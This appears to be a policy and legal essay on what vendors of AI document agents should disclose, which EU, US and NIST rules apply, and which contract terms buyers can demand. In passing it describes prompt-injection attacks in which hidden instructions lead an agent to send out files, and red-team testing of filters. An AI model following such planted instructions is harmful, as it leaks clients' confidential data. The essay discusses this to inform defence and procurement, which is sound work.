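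An attack should stay confidential for no more than the usual 90 days, even though the vendor may never have a complete fix. The vendor should then publish the kind of attack, its success rate before and after the vendor's changes, and any restrictions that still limit the harm.

A vendor can keep its filter rules secret and publish a measurement of how much the filter depends on that secrecy. To measure this, it gives the rules to one group of testers and withholds them from another. If attacks succeed 2% of the time for testers who don't have the rules and 60% of the time for those who do, buyers can see how much a leak would weaken the filter. Buyers also need the false alarm rate, and publishing it gives attackers little help.

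Vendors should make public their revocation delay, which is how long a token keeps working after it is revoked. The firm can't plan its response to a leak without knowing the delay. A thief would learn little from this, because many self-contained tokens have a readable expiry time and the thief can find out the rest by trying the token. A vendor may be embarrassed to publish "28 hours" for one connector, but that would also give it a reason to shorten the delay.

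### When an agent is high-risk under EU law

Articles 11 to 15 of the EU AI Act contain its main duties on documentation, logs, instructions, oversight and security. They apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or machine, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose falls under one of the uses in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review's examples of these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

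After the 2026 amendment, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, says that systems on the market by their start date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents change often, so buyers and vendors may disagree about whether a new model or a new email tool is a significant change.

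The law firm's document agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, but a private firm summarising a folder for its own client isn't a court. The same agent would be high-risk if the firm's HR department used it to rank job applicants.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these rules. Law firms and compliance companies that have read them point out several consequences for agents:

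- The vendor's description of the intended purpose has to be consistent across all its materials, and the vendor of a multi-purpose system must describe the various uses (Gowling WLG).
- Adding a human approval step doesn't remove high-risk status (Arthur Cox).
- A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't help if the marketing invites high-risk uses, and splitting the work among several agents doesn't help either (Secure Privacy).

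Secure Privacy also warns that a buyer who repurposes an AI system for an Annex III use becomes its provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a system. The law firm's HR department could therefore take on the vendor's documentation duties without having the vendor's source code. The guidelines are not legally binding, but PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, expects supervisory authorities to take them into account. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

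### What Articles 11 to 15 require

In the Act's terms, the vendor is normally the provider and the law firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

| Article | The provider's duty | What a buyer of an agent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation and keep it up to date, mainly for authorities | Most of what is in it, because the buyer has no right under this article to see it |
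| 12 | Make the system able to log events automatically | Which records would settle a particular claim, and who writes them |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions on the system's purpose, limits, oversight and logs | The lifetime of each token, unless the provider chooses to include it |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Whether the person who clicked "approve" understood the request |
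| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | What attack success rate is low enough |

Article 13 is the most useful to a buyer because it requires instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". None of the five articles makes the provider publish these facts, so someone comparing products before a purchase might not see them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations isn't evidence that the overseers were aware of this bias.

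Standards may specify some of the details of logging. Zhao and colleagues found in September that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logs, had reached its final draft, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

### Flaw reports, false claims and government purchasing

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software products whether or not they use high-risk AI. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform affected users. From December 2027, it will generally have to publish information about flaws too, but only after it has fixed them.

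A hidden instruction that thieves have used to steal files through an agent seems to fit the Act's definition of an exploited flaw. But the Act may not cover the document agent. The Act covers products such as desktop programs and browser extensions, and the remote processing they depend on, but generally not services that run only on the vendor's servers. A buyer should ask the vendor whether it considers its product covered.

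US federal law has no general list of facts that an agent vendor must disclose, but it prohibits deceptive claims. Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers about something important to them. In 2020, it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let it read customers' meetings, and Zoom settled. The law also protects organizations that buy products. A 2024 settlement with Evolv, which made AI security scanners, let some schools cancel their contracts.

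The ban on deception can make vendors less specific, because a claim like "no call succeeds after five minutes" can turn out to be false, while "industry-leading security" is almost impossible to disprove. A vendor that doesn't mention revocation at all is usually safe from the ban. If vendors had to state their revocation delay, they could no longer avoid this risk by being vague or silent, and the ban would give them a reason to state the delay accurately.

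Governments can also demand facts as customers. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to prevent suppliers from training commercial AI on agencies' non-public data without consent, and to have suppliers notify them before adding new AI features. In December 2025, it told agencies to get certain documents from suppliers of language models, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. That memo was about political neutrality, so a supplier could comply without describing any permission scopes. A September 2026 order told agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", though it left legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*), and some agencies still write "AI" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Searches for newer US rules should therefore include both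 terms.

### NIST's drafts are voluntary

NIST doesn't yet have a template that a vendor could use to document its agent's permissions. The draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (AI 300-1) has templates only for datasets and models, and its definition of a model excludes even the filters that vendors usually supply with one. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) shows that the original topic could have included whole systems. NIST dropped them because it considered system documentation less mature and found too little literature to base a standard on.

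The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, disagreed. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the group's argument that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. The group also told NIST that it had identified several research frameworks for documenting systems. The document agent supports the group's case, because the danger comes from combining a model that hidden instructions can deceive, a broad token and a tool that sends email. A template that covered only the model would omit the token and the email tool.

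Zhao suggested in a comment to NIST that the template also ask what determines whether an action the model proposes takes effect. A vendor could answer in a few lines, and a buyer would learn whether code, a second model or a person makes the final decision. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST says the next version may be the final one. NIST will then submit the template to the committees that write international standards, where NIST will be only one of many participants.

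NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), or AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method for designing an evaluation. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Each organisation chooses tests to suit its goals, so two vendors could both follow the framework and test different things. A buyer who reads "evaluated under AI 200-2" should ask which tests the vendor ran. The document is a draft, and its comment period ended on 6 October.

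AI 800-5, Riggs and colleagues' summary of the comments on agent security, sets no requirements, but it shows that commenters widely agreed security worries are holding back the adoption of agents. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to answer buyers' questions, even if their trade groups oppose a rule.

### What a contract can add

For an ordinary product like the document agent, the contract will probably do more than any of these laws and drafts. The firm could ask for these terms:

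| Term | Wording for the document agent | A reasonable worry for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted facts | "The agent requests only the listed scopes, and the vendor stops using and deletes its tokens within five minutes of disconnection" | It can't promise how fast the mail service refuses a copied token |
| Notice of change | "30 days' notice of any change to the model, tools, scopes or defaults; for urgent security fixes, notice within 24 hours afterwards" | Its model supplier may give less notice than that |
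| Right to test | "The firm may test its named accounts and share the results with its clients and insurer" | Heavy testing could slow the service for others |
| Access to logs | "A full export within one hour of a request, during the contract and for two years after it" | Long storage costs money and creates its own privacy risk |
| Notice of incidents | "Notice within 24 hours of learning that someone may have misused the firm's tokens or data" | It won't know much on the first day |

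The contract should state the facts about permission architecture as warranties that can be audited. A warranty is a promise that gives the buyer a legal claim if it turns out to be false. The buyer should also have the right to end the contract without a penalty if a warranted fact stops being true, because proving the losses from a broken promise can take years.

Many contracts have an "entire agreement" clause, under which only the written contract counts. This can make it much harder for the firm to rely on the vendor's security page, even if the firm read the page before buying. The simplest remedy is to attach a dated copy of the page to the contract. A small firm that can't negotiate anything else might still get this, since the vendor is only confirming what it has already published. If the vendor refuses, the firm should find out which published statements the vendor doesn't want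 to guarantee.

### Who controls the agent and who pays for the breach

Technology lawyers often deal with a mismatch between control and liability. When a law firm uses an agent, the vendor writes the harness, stores the tokens and decides when to update the model, but the firm owes its client confidentiality and has to explain any leak. If the leak involves personal data under EU law, the firm normally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator, while the vendor only has to tell the firm "without undue delay". The contract may also limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees.

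Suppose the agent costs $30,000 a year, the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, and a serious leak costs the firm $2 million. The firm would bear at least 98.5% of the loss. Suppose also that the vendor has 100 such customers and could spend $200,000 on a change that cuts each customer's yearly risk of a leak from 3% to 1%. The change would prevent an average of $4 million in losses a year, but it would save the vendor only $60,000 in payments because of the limit. The vendor therefore has little financial reason to make the change unless it expects to lose customers over a leak.

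*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes a related problem. A company loses power over more of the controls as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents. If the client's agent receives the summary and forwards it to a third party, neither the law firm nor its vendor can stop it.

Unlimited liability would bankrupt a small vendor before it paid, so a more realistic contract would set a higher limit for data leaks, require insurance that covers prompt injection, and make each side pay for failures in the parts it controls. The vendor would pay if someone stole tokens from its store or an update removed the recipient check. The firm would pay if it connected the managing partner's account after the vendor told it to create a separate one. To apply those terms after a leak, both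 sides need records that show which control failed, so the firm should agree on access to the logs before it agrees on the limit.
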